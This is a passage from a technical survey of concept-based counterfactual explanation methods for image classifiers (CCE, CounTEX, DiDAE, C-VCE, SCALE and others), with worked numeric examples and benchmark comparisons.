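In the first round, the cross-entropy falls by about 1.64 per unit of stripes while the penalties rise by 0.11, so the weight for stripes moves from 0 to about 0.015. The weight for grass also rises, but the projection returns it to 0. If a third concept, "hooves", raised the class margin by only 0.1 per unit, it would lower the cross-entropy by 0.08 per unit. This is less than the L1 penalty of 0.1, so its weight would stay at 0. When κᵢ = 0, every concept's range ends at zero, so the projection turns small leftover weights into exact zeros. CCE therefore doesn't need the separate shrinking step that the search for fault-lines uses.

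However, the search doesn't stop at 0.75. The table shows the objective for several weights on stripes, assuming zebra and dog are the only classes.

| Weight on stripes | Class margin | Probability of zebra | Cross-entropy | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 18% | 1.70 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 1.25 (the bound) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
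| 2.17 (not allowed) | 2.84 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence grows after the flip, so CCE stops only at the bound and reports a score of 1.25. Without the bound, it would continue to 2.17 units, where the stripes margin is nearly twice the largest in the data. The scores therefore rank the concepts but don't give the smallest change that flips the prediction. Raising the penalties is an unreliable fix because they would have to total 1 instead of 0.11 for the search to end at exactly 0.75, and with any larger total the prediction would never flip. It is easier to run CCE as usual and then scale all the weights down together until just before the prediction changes back.

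When the head is linear, as in a standard ResNet-18 cut after its average-pooling layer, the objective is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. An explanation takes less than 0.3 seconds on one processor, while a fault-line takes about 40 seconds on a graphics card.

CCE can also explain a set of mistakes with one shared list of weights. It averages both the cross-entropy and the bounds over the images. Averaging the bounds weakens the guarantee for individual images. If one photograph allows 1.25 units of water and another allows none because it already shows water, the shared limit is about 0.63, so the search may add water to the second photograph.

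### Concepts defined by words

Both the edit and its bounds depend on the SVMs, and therefore on the images chosen to represent each concept. Kim, Oh and colleagues tested how stable the concept vectors are in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*. They fitted each concept twice, using different random selections of 30 positive and 30 negative images from CCE's collection. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, and other concepts gave similar results. When CCE explained the same predictions with each set of vectors, the concept rankings correlated only weakly. CCE normally uses 100 images of each kind, so the test probably overstates the instability, but many users with a new concept will have no more than 30.

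CounTEX (2023) needs no concept images. It defines a concept as the difference between two text vectors in CLIP's shared space for images and text. For stripes, it subtracts the vector for "a photo of object" from the vector for "a photo of striped object" and rescales the result to length 1. It uses other phrasings for settings, materials and parts, such as "a photo of object on snow".

The classifier's activations lie in a different space, so CounTEX trains two small networks. One, P, translates the classifier's activations into CLIP vectors, and the other, Q, translates them back. Training requires only unlabelled images, because both models can encode the same picture and the networks learn to match the results. An additional term penalises any difference between the original activations and their round trip through both networks. If V contains the text directions, the head receives

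z′ = Q(P(z) + wV).

CounTEX's search minimises the cross-entropy, the L1 and L2 penalties and an identity term, which is the average squared change in the CLIP vector. It stops as soon as the prediction changes, a rule that would have ended the search for stripes above just past 0.75. The identity term limits the edit as a whole, but CounTEX doesn't bound individual concepts, so the edit can still add something the picture already shows.

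The translation also loses a good deal of information. The activations that Q reconstructed from CLIP's image vectors had a normalised squared error of 0.33 for ResNet18 and 0.23 for ResNet50. On the same measure, two pictures of the same class differ by about 0.71 for ResNet18 and 0.77 for ResNet50, so the translation still preserves much of the content. Translating the activations to CLIP's space and back could change the prediction even without a concept edit. Running the head on the unedited Q(P(z)) detects this. As with factorisation, a remedy is to add only the difference between the edited and unedited translations to the original activations.

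Kim and colleagues compared CounTEX with CCE on pictures of animals and birds with lists of attributes for each class. For a change from zebra to polar bear, a correct explanation should rank attributes that only polar bears have above attributes that only zebras have. The table gives the probability that a random pair of attributes, one of each kind, is in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5.

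| Classifier | Animals, CCE | Animals, CounTEX | Birds, CCE | Birds, CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear head | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX scores highest in every comparison, though part of its lead may be due to poor example images for CCE, which came from a web search. The test also treats the differences between the animals as the correct answer, regardless of what the classifier uses. A method could therefore get a perfect score by reporting those differences without examining the classifier, and a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a shortcut could score badly.

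More direct evidence comes from an example in which a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. CounTEX ranked "water" as the concept to add and "field" as the one to remove. When the researchers used an image generator to replace the background with water, the prediction changed to hippopotamus. They then found that most rhinoceroses in the training images stood in fields and many hippopotamuses were near water.

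### Why one class and not another

A counterfactual search produces an edit. Sometimes an engineer mainly wants to know which concepts in the image favour one class over a similar one. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the gap between two class scores among the concepts of an NMF bank. If G(u) is the gap when the head receives the reconstruction from coefficients u, concept i receives

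CCIᵢ = uᵢ × (average of ∂G/∂uᵢ on the straight path from 0 to u).

This applies integrated gradients to the gap instead of a single class score. With a linear head, the derivative is constant, so removing a concept lowers the reconstructed gap by exactly that concept's CCI.

The CCI is a concept's effect on the predicted class's score minus its effect on the alternative's. If a picture of a beagle contains 2 units of "long ears", and each unit raises the beagle score by 3 and the English foxhound score by 2.8, the CCI of "long ears" is 6 − 5.6 = 0.4. If the picture also contains one unit of "tan face", which raises the beagle score by 1 and lowers the foxhound score by 0.5, the CCI of "tan face" is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An ordinary importance score for "beagle" would rank the ears far higher, even though the face does more to distinguish the two breeds.

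Visser and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet50. Several concepts that were important for "beagle" raised the scores for both beagle and foxhound, so their effects largely cancelled. One concept that was only moderately important for "beagle" strongly favoured the foxhound. In a comparison with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more concepts clearly supported the beagle. Across 202 class pairs, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved the gap between the class scores in the predicted direction more than removing two random ones did. The advantage over ordinary class importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the alternative class.

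The method can find concepts to remove but not concepts to add, because a concept with a coefficient of zero always has a CCI of zero. The stripes missing from the zebra would therefore not appear in the explanation. In the experiments, the concepts came from images of one class only, although the method allows a concept bank shared by both classes. Visser and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, because NMF reconstructs the activations imperfectly. However, they found that the ranking and signs held up when they edited the original activations.

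### Sets of concepts that keep or change a prediction

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define "smallest" precisely in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when every other concept is erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction while every other concept stays. Both must be subset-minimal, meaning the set no longer works if any member is left out.

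Suppose horns contribute 4 to a goat's lead over a sheep, beard and hooves contribute 2 each, and everything else contributes −3, for a total lead of 5. Keeping only the horns of these three concepts leaves a lead of 1, so {horns} is an abductive explanation. Keeping only the beard and hooves also leaves 1, and neither is enough alone, so {beard, hooves} is another. Both are subset-minimal even though one is twice as large. Changing the prediction requires erasing the horns and either the beard or the hooves, which gives two contrastive explanations. In this example and in general, every contrastive explanation shares at least one concept with every abductive explanation, and one of the search algorithms uses this property to find both kinds together.

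In principle, checking whether a set preserves the prediction requires testing every combination of the other concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, so that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original class. Each check then takes only one run of the head. They report evidence that the assumption suits their models, but a single concept that counts against the class can violate it. If the goat's coat also has a woolly patch worth −2, the horns alone preserve "goat" when the wool is erased but not when it is restored.

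Even if each check takes little compute, the number of possible concept sets is enormous. One algorithm checks only sets of one or two concepts, and 300 concepts already give 45,150 of these. Another algorithm tests whether the explanations found for one image also work for others that the model classifies in the same way. For a ResNet18 and correctly classified images of cars, this raised the average number of contrastive explanations per image from 8 to about 1,600 with one of the erasure methods. Many different lists of concepts can therefore explain such a prediction, and if a method returns only one, its starting point, penalties or search order determine which.

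Canizales and colleagues suggest choosing explanations that recur. In the four groups of images they examined in most detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones.

Recurring explanations can still be strange. For satellite pictures of annual crops, the most widely applicable explanations for a CLIP classifier included "fairy" and "coal". The classifier may really depend on something that resembles coal, or the name may just match the vector poorly. The text names come from CLIP, and for the other classifiers they also depend on a translation between two spaces, as in CounTEX.

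### Models trained to give counterfactuals

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) adds a generator that proposes a second list of concepts for any class the user requests. In the paper's example, the model grades an X-ray with "narrow joint space" and "bone spurs" as grade 2 arthritis. Removing the bone spurs leaves the grade unchanged, and the counterfactual for grade 1 removes the narrow joint space instead.

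The model, CF-CBM, encodes the image as a probability distribution over a compact internal code. It then computes the distribution of a second code from a sample of the first, the current concepts and class, and the requested class. It decodes this second code into the new concepts. During training, the requested classes are chosen at random. The training objective rewards new concepts that lead to the requested class, and penalises differences between the two distributions to keep changes to the concepts small. Because the model has learned which concepts occur together, it can avoid unrealistic combinations without a separate bound for each concept. Sampling the second code several times gives several alternative sets of concepts.

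Dominici and colleagues compared the model with four existing counterfactual generators, which they applied to the concepts of ordinary bottleneck models. The table shows how often the new concepts produced the requested class.

| Generator | Simple shapes | Sum of two digits | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayCon | 100% | 94.6% | 66.2% |
| C-CHVAE | 98.4% | 94.7% | 78.7% |
| VAE-CF | 100% | 82.0% | 95.2% |
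| VCNet | 100% | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| CF-CBM | 100% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

CF-CBM took a few seconds on the bird dataset, which has 118 concepts and 200 classes, while BayCon and C-CHVAE took up to several hours. The comparison didn't include CCE, which is also fast, so speed alone is a weak reason to train a new model.

Joint training also changed what the classifier relied on. In a version of the shapes data where colour strongly correlated with the class, changing the colour had an average effect of 0.17 on an ordinary bottleneck model's prediction and 0.02 on CF-CBM's, probably because training for counterfactuals with few changes favours a classifier that depends on few concepts. This improves the classifier, but the counterfactuals explain the newly trained model, so they can't help an engineer explain a mistake by a different classifier already in use. Dominici and colleagues also note that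 the generator doesn't guarantee the smallest change and that training requires concept labels.

### Replacing one concept with another

CCE uses the same vector to detect a concept and to change it. With separate decoding and encoding directions, an edit can set a concept to a chosen level without disturbing what the detector had to cancel out. If r is the decoding direction, s the encoding direction and r · s = 1, the edit

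z′ = z + (t − r · z)s

changes the reading from r · z to the target t. In the earlier example with stripes and bright light, the activations were (5, 2), s was (1, 0) and r was (1, −1), so the stripes reading was 3. Lowering it to 0.5 gives (2.5, 2) and leaves the light at 2.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* sets the target from real examples, using either the average reading where the concept is present or absent, or a high or low quantile of the readings. Both options keep the edited level within the observed range, much as CCE's bounds do.

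In the example of the road and the building, the ResNet18 correctly predicted "driveway" with 69% confidence before the edit. Afterwards, its top prediction was "apartment building" with only 22% confidence, which was enough because the network classifies images into 365 scene types. A prediction this uncertain could easily change again with a slightly different edit. People also chose which concepts to exchange, so the example doesn't show that the changes were the smallest possible.

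CCE's bounds also work when detection and editing use separate directions. The detector still measures the margin, and the bound is the remaining distance divided by cᵢ · v, the amount that one unit of the editing vector v adds to the margin. This amount equals Mᵢ only when v is CCE's own scaled vector.

### Correlated concept vectors

As with duplicate clusters, the search can substitute one concept for another when their vectors point in similar directions. Kim, Oh and colleagues found that, for a picture of a green Granny Smith apple, CCE's explanation for changing the prediction to "strawberry" strongly removed "grass", although the picture contained no grass. Pictures of green things often show grass, and pictures of grass are nearly always green, so the vectors for "green" and "grass" are similar. CCE's lower bound should have prevented it from removing an absent concept, but the SVM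 for grass probably responded to the green apple. If so, the bound and the edit both confused green with grass.

Correlated vectors can also push a margin past its maximum, because CCE sets each concept's upper bound as if no other concept changed. Suppose "striped" and "banded" each have a margin of −1 and a maximum of 4, and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Adding 1 unit of either vector raises its own concept's margin by 4, so the limit for each is 1.25 units. Adding 1 unit of both respects these limits, but the banded vector raises the striped margin by another 3.2, which brings it to 6.2. Recalculating all the margins after the edit reveals the problem, and a stricter search could limit the final margins instead of the individual weights.

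The L2 penalty makes two nearly identical concept vectors more likely to appear together in an explanation. Splitting a weight of 0.8 on one vector into 0.4 on each barely changes the edit and leaves the L1 penalty the same, but it lowers the L2 penalty, so the explanation lists two names for one change.

One of the erasure methods that Canizales and colleagues use makes the shortest change to the activations that sets the erased concept's score to zero and leaves every other concept's score the same. For the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the activations (2, 1) have scores of 2 and 2.2. Subtracting the first concept gives (0, 1), which lowers the second score to 0.6. The method instead gives (0, 3.67), which preserves the 2.2 but moves the activations by 3.3 rather than 2. If the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the distance would be 6.4. The more similar two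 concept vectors are, the further the activations have to move to erase one concept without changing the other's score, and the less the result may resemble a real image.

Besides high cosine similarities within the bank, a warning sign is a ranking that changes when the vectors are fitted again with different images.

### A missing concept

If the bank doesn't contain the concept behind a mistake, the search usually still finds an answer. Abid and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained to rely on known shortcuts. They removed the true concept from the bank and averaged the concept rankings over 50 mistakes. For a classifier that associated dogs with snow, the top five concepts were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". For one that associated dogs with beds, they were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard".

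Anyone who saw the second list would probably think of a bed. In the first, only "mountain" suggests snow, and someone who didn't already know the answer might investigate cars. When the classifier associated bears with chairs, the search returned "food", "candlestick", "plate", "lamp" and "fabric", which suggest a dining room more than a chair. A list of loosely related concepts is therefore a sign that the bank may be missing a concept that often appears with them. Adding the suspected concept to the bank and repeating the search shows whether it ranks first.

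The search can flip a prediction even when the bank lacks the right concept, because it can combine many vectors to approximate a direction that matches no single concept in the bank. Random vectors were similarly enough for an accurate bottleneck model. In photographs of skin, CCE sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because their vectors resembled skin textures for which the bank had no concept. Abid and colleagues argue that users can easily discard such suggestions. That may be true for an ashcan in a medical image, but a wrong concept that sounds plausible is harder to notice.

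### Several equally small answers

Suppose a mane raises the zebra's class margin by 2 per unit, as stripes do. Then 0.75 units of either would reach the tie, and the penalties don't favor either one. A small change in the vectors can determine which concept appears in the explanation.

To check for alternative explanations, one can set both bounds of the first answer's main concept to zero and run CCE again. If another concept flips the prediction with an edit of nearly the same size, the explanation should list both. If the edit has to be much larger, or no permitted edit changes the prediction, the first concept was harder to replace. For a systematic fault, a concept that recurs across many mistakes is a better candidate for repair than the top concept for any one image.

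### Activations unlike any real image

An edit can stay within all of CCE's bounds and still produce activations that no photograph would, because the bounds don't restrict how concepts are combined or anything the concept bank doesn't measure. The risk of hidden pathways also applies to the skin classifier that Abid and colleagues explained, because its head had a hidden layer of 256 units.

Rebuilding activations from concepts can change a model's prediction even when no concept is edited. One erasure method used by Canizales and colleagues rebuilds the activations from a few concepts. On their VGG19 networks, this step alone often changed the prediction, so they dropped the method for those networks. Before computing any counterfactual that depends on a reconstruction, researchers should run the head on the rebuilt but unedited activations.

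Another simple check for ResNet-18 is to count the channels that an edit makes negative. The final activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so they can never be negative, but SVM vectors have negative entries, and adding them can push a channel below zero. For example, if a channel has an activation of 0.3 and the "stripes" vector has an entry of −0.2 there, adding 0.75 units with a maximum margin of 4 lowers the channel by 0.75 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.6, to −0.3. This check takes no extra data, and any negative channel shows that the edit is impossible, though an edit without any may still be unrealistic.

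## Turning an activation edit into an image

Decoding an edit means generating an image to match the edited activations, so that people can see what a concept vector changes. Checks on the activations themselves, such as counting negative channels, can show that an edit is impossible but not what it means. The decoded image is also an ordinary input that passes through every layer of the classifier, so a flipped prediction no longer depends on overwriting activations partway through the network.

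Decoding an edit into an image can show that a direction's name is misleading. In the railway example, an automatic labelling method had named two directions in the concept bank "bin" and "travelling", but when Bender and colleagues decoded edits along these directions, both changed the body of the railway car. Decoding can also show that a direction mixes more than one property. For synthetic images of a small square on a plain background, SVD found one direction for the square's brightness and one for the background's, but two others each mixed horizontal and vertical position.

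### How DiDAE edits and decodes

Bender and colleagues call their method DiDAE, short for "disentangled diffusion autoencoder". Its decoder is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Explaining an image works as follows:

1. Run the image through a frozen encoder to get its activations z, and calculate the coefficient c of each concept.
2. Choose a concept and decide whether to increase or decrease it.
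3. Move its coefficient to the end of the range seen in a set of validation images. If that value is c′ and the concept vector is v, the edited activations are z′ = z + (c′ − c)v.
4. Invert the image, which means finding the noise from which the decoder would generate it, given z.
5. Run the decoder again from the same noise, but with z′ in place of z.
6. Classify the new image, and encode it to check that the concept has changed as requested.

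If labels are available, DiDAE builds its concept bank by fitting perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. Otherwise it uses SVD or a sparse autoencoder.

Like CCE's bounds, the range in step 3 doesn't restrict how concepts are combined. It also depends on the most extreme validation image, so a single outlier can permit an unrealistic edit. Still, it worked better on face photographs than fixed rules did. Setting a coefficient to zero barely changed the picture, and multiplying it by −4 produced unnatural faces.

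The encoder can be separate from the classifier under study. In the main experiment on faces, the classifier was a ResNet-18, but the edits changed the activations of CLIP. To connect the two, DiDAE fits a linear function of the encoder's activations, called a probe, to the gap between the classifier's two class scores. If the classifier is a linear head on the same encoder, the head serves as the probe and no approximation is needed.

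### How far a concept has to move

Write the probe as P(z) = w·z + b, where a positive value means one class and a negative value the other. Moving a concept's coefficient by δ gives

P(z + δv) = w·z + δ(w·v) + b = P(z) + δ(w·v).

The boundary between the classes lies where this is zero, so the step that reaches it is

δ* = −P(z) / (w·v).

Suppose P(z) is 1.2 and w·v is −0.4. Each unit of the concept lowers the probe's score by 0.4, so reaching the boundary takes 3 units. If the concept's coefficient starts at 1 and its largest value in the validation images is 3, the edit can add only 2 units. The score then falls only to 0.4, so this concept can't flip the prediction alone.

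DiDAE can then edit a pair of concepts. Suppose another concept has w·v = 0.3 and its coefficient can fall by 1.5. Lowering it by that much reduces the score by another 0.45, to −0.05, which flips the prediction. Pairs are most useful with sparse autoencoders, where a single coefficient often can't move far enough to flip the prediction. However, the bank of 6,144 directions contains nearly 38 million ordered pairs, so the search needs a short list of candidates.

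DiDAE uses δ* only to test whether the permitted edit is long enough. The edit always goes to the end of the range. If the range allowed 5 units in the example, DiDAE would add all 5, even though 3 are enough to reach the boundary. This makes the change easier to see, but the picture doesn't show the smallest change that flips the prediction. Finding that change would require decoding several shorter edits.

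The shortest route to the boundary runs along w and has length |P(z)| / ‖w‖. If w has length 0.6, this is 2 units, compared with 3 along the concept vector. However, moving along w changes every concept the probe depends on. For a blond-hair classifier, an earlier autoencoder method that used this route changed hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. This route also gives only one explanation per image, whereas DiDAE can produce one for each concept.

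### From activations back to pixels

To train the decoder, Bender and colleagues mix each image x with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε.

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the image gradually disappears. The decoder receives xₜ, t and the encoder's activations for the clean image, and learns to predict ε. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image remains.

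Starting from fresh noise would produce a zebra with stronger stripes, but not the one in the photograph. Inversion avoids this by recovering noise that preserves details the activations don't determine, such as pose, layout and fine texture. DDIM inversion runs a deterministic version of the generation process backwards, from the image to noise, but small errors build up and blur fine detail.

Edit-friendly DDPM inversion avoids these errors. It creates a noisy copy of the image for every step, then records the random component that takes the decoder from each copy to the next. Replaying these components with the original activations returns the original image, apart from rounding error, and replaying them with z′ gives the counterfactual.

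### Latent, ambient and verified flips

A latent flip occurs when the edited activations cross the probe's boundary. Checking for one takes only a few multiplications, but the classifier's prediction may not change when the probe's does. An ambient flip occurs when the classifier changes its prediction on the decoded image. An ambient flip is verified if re-encoding the decoded image shows that the concept's coefficient moved in the requested direction.

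Many latent flips are lost before or during verification. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, edits to a "water jet" concept produced 444 latent flips, 109 ambient flips and 92 verified ones. Edits to a concept automatically named "hertfordshire" produced 309 latent flips but only 4 verified ones.

Verification tests the direction of the change but not its size, and it ignores the other concepts. Suppose an edit is meant to add 2 units of stripes, but the decoded image gains 0.1 units of stripes and 3 of grass. The flip would still count as verified for stripes. Reporting the changes in all the coefficients would show this.

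### DiDAE compared with earlier explainers

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with other image-generating methods on three datasets, each with a known shortcut. In Square, the task is to classify the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In Camelyon17, the task is to recognise tumour tissue, and the shortcut is the hospital that supplied the sample.

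The main baselines run the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model. DiME estimates a clean image at every denoising step and uses the classifier's gradient on that estimate to guide the next step. FastDiME does this with less computation. SCE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also limits the changes to parts of the image and searches for several different explanations. DAE is the autoencoder method that moves straight towards the boundary.

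The table shows how many counterfactuals each method generated per second on one graphics card, and the resulting repair gain. To measure the gain, Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier with counterfactuals that changed only the shortcut, then tested it on real images. The gain is the percentage of the original error that retraining removed, with every combination of class and shortcut weighted equally. For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts the error from 40% to 10%, which is a gain of 75.

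| Method | Square, speed | Square, gain | CelebA, speed | CelebA, gain | Camelyon17, speed | Camelyon17, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 57.1 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 5.0 | 1.07 | 12.5 |
| DiME | 0.03 | 69.1 | 0.02 | 16.0 | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 66.3 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 0.43 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 90.6 | 0.02 | 23.4 | 0.02 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 77.0 | 14.3 | 35.5 | 0.35 | 35.0 |

DiDAE was about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on Square, but its gain was clearly lower. Square suits SCE because the square and its background occupy separate parts of the image. DiDAE had the higher gain on face images, where the regions showing hair colour and gender overlap. It also had a higher gain than SCE on Camelyon17, but the difference could be due to chance, because SCE had only one run and DiDAE's four runs had a standard deviation of 10 points. On that dataset, DiDAE was only about 17 times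 as fast as SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME.

The inversion method also affects the ranking. In a single run on Square, DDIM inversion raised DiDAE's gain from 79.2 to 88.6, close to SCE's result. On CelebA, the same change lowered the gain from 32.7 to 21.3, probably because edits to a whole face need a more exact reconstruction.

Part of DiDAE's lead on CelebA may come from labels, an advantage the table doesn't show. Its concept bank contained only two directions, which Bender and colleagues had fitted to the labels for blond hair (the correct feature) and gender (the shortcut). On Square, directions from SVD gave almost the same gain as labelled ones, but the encoder had learned from the true brightness values. Camelyon17 is the fairest test because its concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, but its result is also the least certain.

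Other measures compare the images themselves. All are percentages, and higher is better.

| Measure | Square, SCE | Square, DiDAE | CelebA, SCE | CelebA, DiDAE | Camelyon17, SCE | Camelyon17, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a transferable flip | 92.1 | 81.9 | 96.5 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 58.3 |
| Flips that transfer | 93.4 | 84.3 | 96.5 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 61.7 |
| Difference between two attempts | 73.3 | 66.1 | 22.8 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
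| Concentration on one feature | 84.0 | 75.5 | 29.5 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 31.5 |

A flip transfers if a separately trained copy of the classifier also changes its prediction. SCE flipped far more of the CelebA images than DiDAE did, partly because DiDAE changes one concept at a time. The classifier relied on both hair colour and gender, so when DiDAE edited only the hair, the unchanged gender still counted towards the original class.

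An edit that transfers to other classifiers may still be meaningless, because adversarial patterns can fool several classifiers trained on the same data. On random samples from CelebA, SCE often changed the prediction with masks and textures that don't belong on a face. The repair gain is harder to inflate with meaningless patterns, because training on them teaches the classifier little about the shortcut.

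### Other ways to generate the picture

Goldwasser and Hooker search directly in the compact code u from which a generator G produces images. If f is the classifier's score for the desired class, each step is

u ← u + η∇ᵤ f(G(u)),

where η is the step size. The search stops when the score reaches its target, for example 0.75, so every success is an ambient flip. Because the method works with existing generators and has no penalty weights to tune, it is easy to set up. However, nothing restricts the search to named concepts, so the explanation has to come afterwards. For photographs of faces, Goldwasser and Hooker trained a simple classifier for each labelled attribute and measured how its output changed. In one gender counterfactual, the hair became much shorter, but none of the scores showed this because the dataset has no label for hair length.

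C-VCE puts the concepts inside the diffusion model. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, add a concept bottleneck to the middle of the denoising network. At every step, the first half of the network predicts attributes such as "smiling" from the noisy image, and a user can replace these predictions before the second half estimates the noise. If ε₀ is the estimate with the network's own concepts and ε₁ the estimate with the requested ones, C-VCE uses

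ε₀ + (1 + s)(ε₁ − ε₀).

The standard setting, s = 3, quadruples the effect of the requested concepts. A mask confines the edit to positions with a large gradient for the requested concept, and C-VCE pulls the rest of the image back towards the original.

On CelebA, C-VCE produced the requested attribute in 97.9% of images, while L-DVCE, which guides a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients, did so in 99.8%. But C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% of L-DVCE's. These results measure the quality of the edits. The concept layer is part of the generator, so finding out which concepts another classifier relies on still requires running that classifier on the images.

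Concept vectors can also work in a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) fitted a vector for each chest X-ray finding, using 250 images with the finding and 250 without. They added and subtracted the vector, decoded both results and mapped where the images changed. They compared these maps with boxes around the finding by dividing the overlapping area by the combined area.

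The best vectors scored 0.36 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.29 for Latent Shift, an existing method that follows a classifier's gradient. The concept vectors did worse on the other four findings. They scored 0.04 for collapsed lung tissue, compared with 0.10 for Latent Shift, and both methods scored close to zero for small nodules. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that this is because the autoencoder loses small details and because small findings appear in different places, while the heart stays in roughly the same position. Their method shows how the autoencoder represents a concept, but it doesn't explain a prediction because it uses no disease classifier.

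A class can also contain several visual types, each of which needs its own picture. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) merged photographs of people with blond hair and people with a fringe into one class. It then clustered the activations of a diffusion autoencoder with k-means, fitted a direction for each cluster and decoded an edit along each direction. Unlike DISSECT, an earlier method, DifCluE can add a cluster without retraining the generator. DifCluE's images were somewhat more realistic, but classifiers trained on DISSECT's images did slightly better on real photographs.

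### SCALE: edits across a whole tissue slide

Pathology slides are far too large for an image generator to process at once, and the evidence for a diagnosis may extend across much of the tissue. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits small tiles one after another, starting with those that the classifier gives the largest attention weights.

The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 directions, trained on 141 million tiles. SCALE selects the concept whose attention-weighted activation differs most between the desired class and the original one. It then averages the coefficients of the ten tiles that activate this concept most strongly. If u is a tile's list of coefficients and p is this average, the edit is

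u′ = u + 0.9(p − u).

SCALE converts u′ back to activations and mixes 10% of the result with 90% of the tile's original activations. A diffusion model generates the new tissue in overlapping windows, each of which includes the results of earlier edits. This reduced the extra discontinuity at the windows' borders by about 80% compared with generating them independently. SCALE then encodes the new tiles and runs the same slide classifier again.

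On slides of normal colon tissue, the average tumour probability rose from about 0.02 to 0.72 after SCALE edited 50 tiles, and to 0.99 after it edited 140. Changing the prediction for head and neck cancers from negative to positive for human papillomavirus was much harder. The probability passed 0.5 only after SCALE had edited half of the tissue.

Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 58 of the 60 assessments, they found that the edited image fitted the desired class better than the original did. In 55, they rated SCALE's image more plausible than those from both independent windows and edits to a single sparse-autoencoder coefficient. Editing one coefficient often produced artefacts or unrelated changes. The plausibility test compared only generated images, so it doesn't show whether pathologists could distinguish them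 from real tissue.

SCALE's edits also change more than the name of the selected concept suggests. The average p includes every property that the ten tiles share, so a flip shows that the classifier responds to tissue of this general kind, but not which property mattered.

### What the decoder may add or hide

The main objection to decoded counterfactuals is that the decoder has learned which things usually appear together, so it may add changes that were not part of the activation edit or leave out changes that were. A viewer who sees only the picture can't tell which changes come from the decoder and which from the classifier.

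A decoder can change more of an image than the edit specifies. In DiDAE's railway images, edits along the "tracks" direction changed only one coefficient but often rearranged the whole scene and left no railway car in it. Bender and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that photographs of two ImageNet classes form many separate groups, so a flip may force the decoder to jump from one group to another. C-VCE also removed makeup when the requested change was only from female to male, because the two attributes are correlated in CelebA.

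C-VCE also shows how a decoder can hide an edit. When Oueslati and colleagues requested beards on women's faces, a rare combination in the data, only 1.3% of C-VCE's images had a detectable beard, compared with 74.8% of L-DVCE's, though L-DVCE's images often had visible artefacts. This suppression is a serious drawback for explaining a classifier, because the rare combination may be what exposes a shortcut. Oueslati and colleagues consider it an advantage because it keeps the images realistic.

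Inversion can also hide an edit. If the recovered noise contains nearly all the information in the image, the new activations have little effect on the decoder's output. For the ImageNet classifiers, Bender and colleagues therefore amplified the difference between the old and new activations during decoding. This makes the edit visible, but the resulting image may exaggerate it.

Decoding the classifier's own activations, rather than those of a separate encoder, removes one source of mismatch. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) moved the activations along the shortest route to the decision boundary and slightly past it, then trained a generator to turn them into an image. The classifier's last layer had lost fine detail, so they also gave the generator features from earlier layers. When they left these features unedited, only 3% of the images were classified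 as the desired class, because the generator could copy the original image without using the edit. Adding a module that adjusts the earlier features, and a mask that limits where they change, raised this to 94%.

This approach has a different risk. The generator's training rewards images that get the intended prediction, so the generator can learn to add adversarial noise. Chowdhury and colleagues found that theirs did this when they used an ordinary penalty on the distance from the original image. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between images roughly proportional to distances between activations, but some images just past the boundary still looked adversarial, including a coat that the classifier labelled a shirt. DiDAE's decoder is trained without the classifier, so its training doesn't reward adversarial noise.

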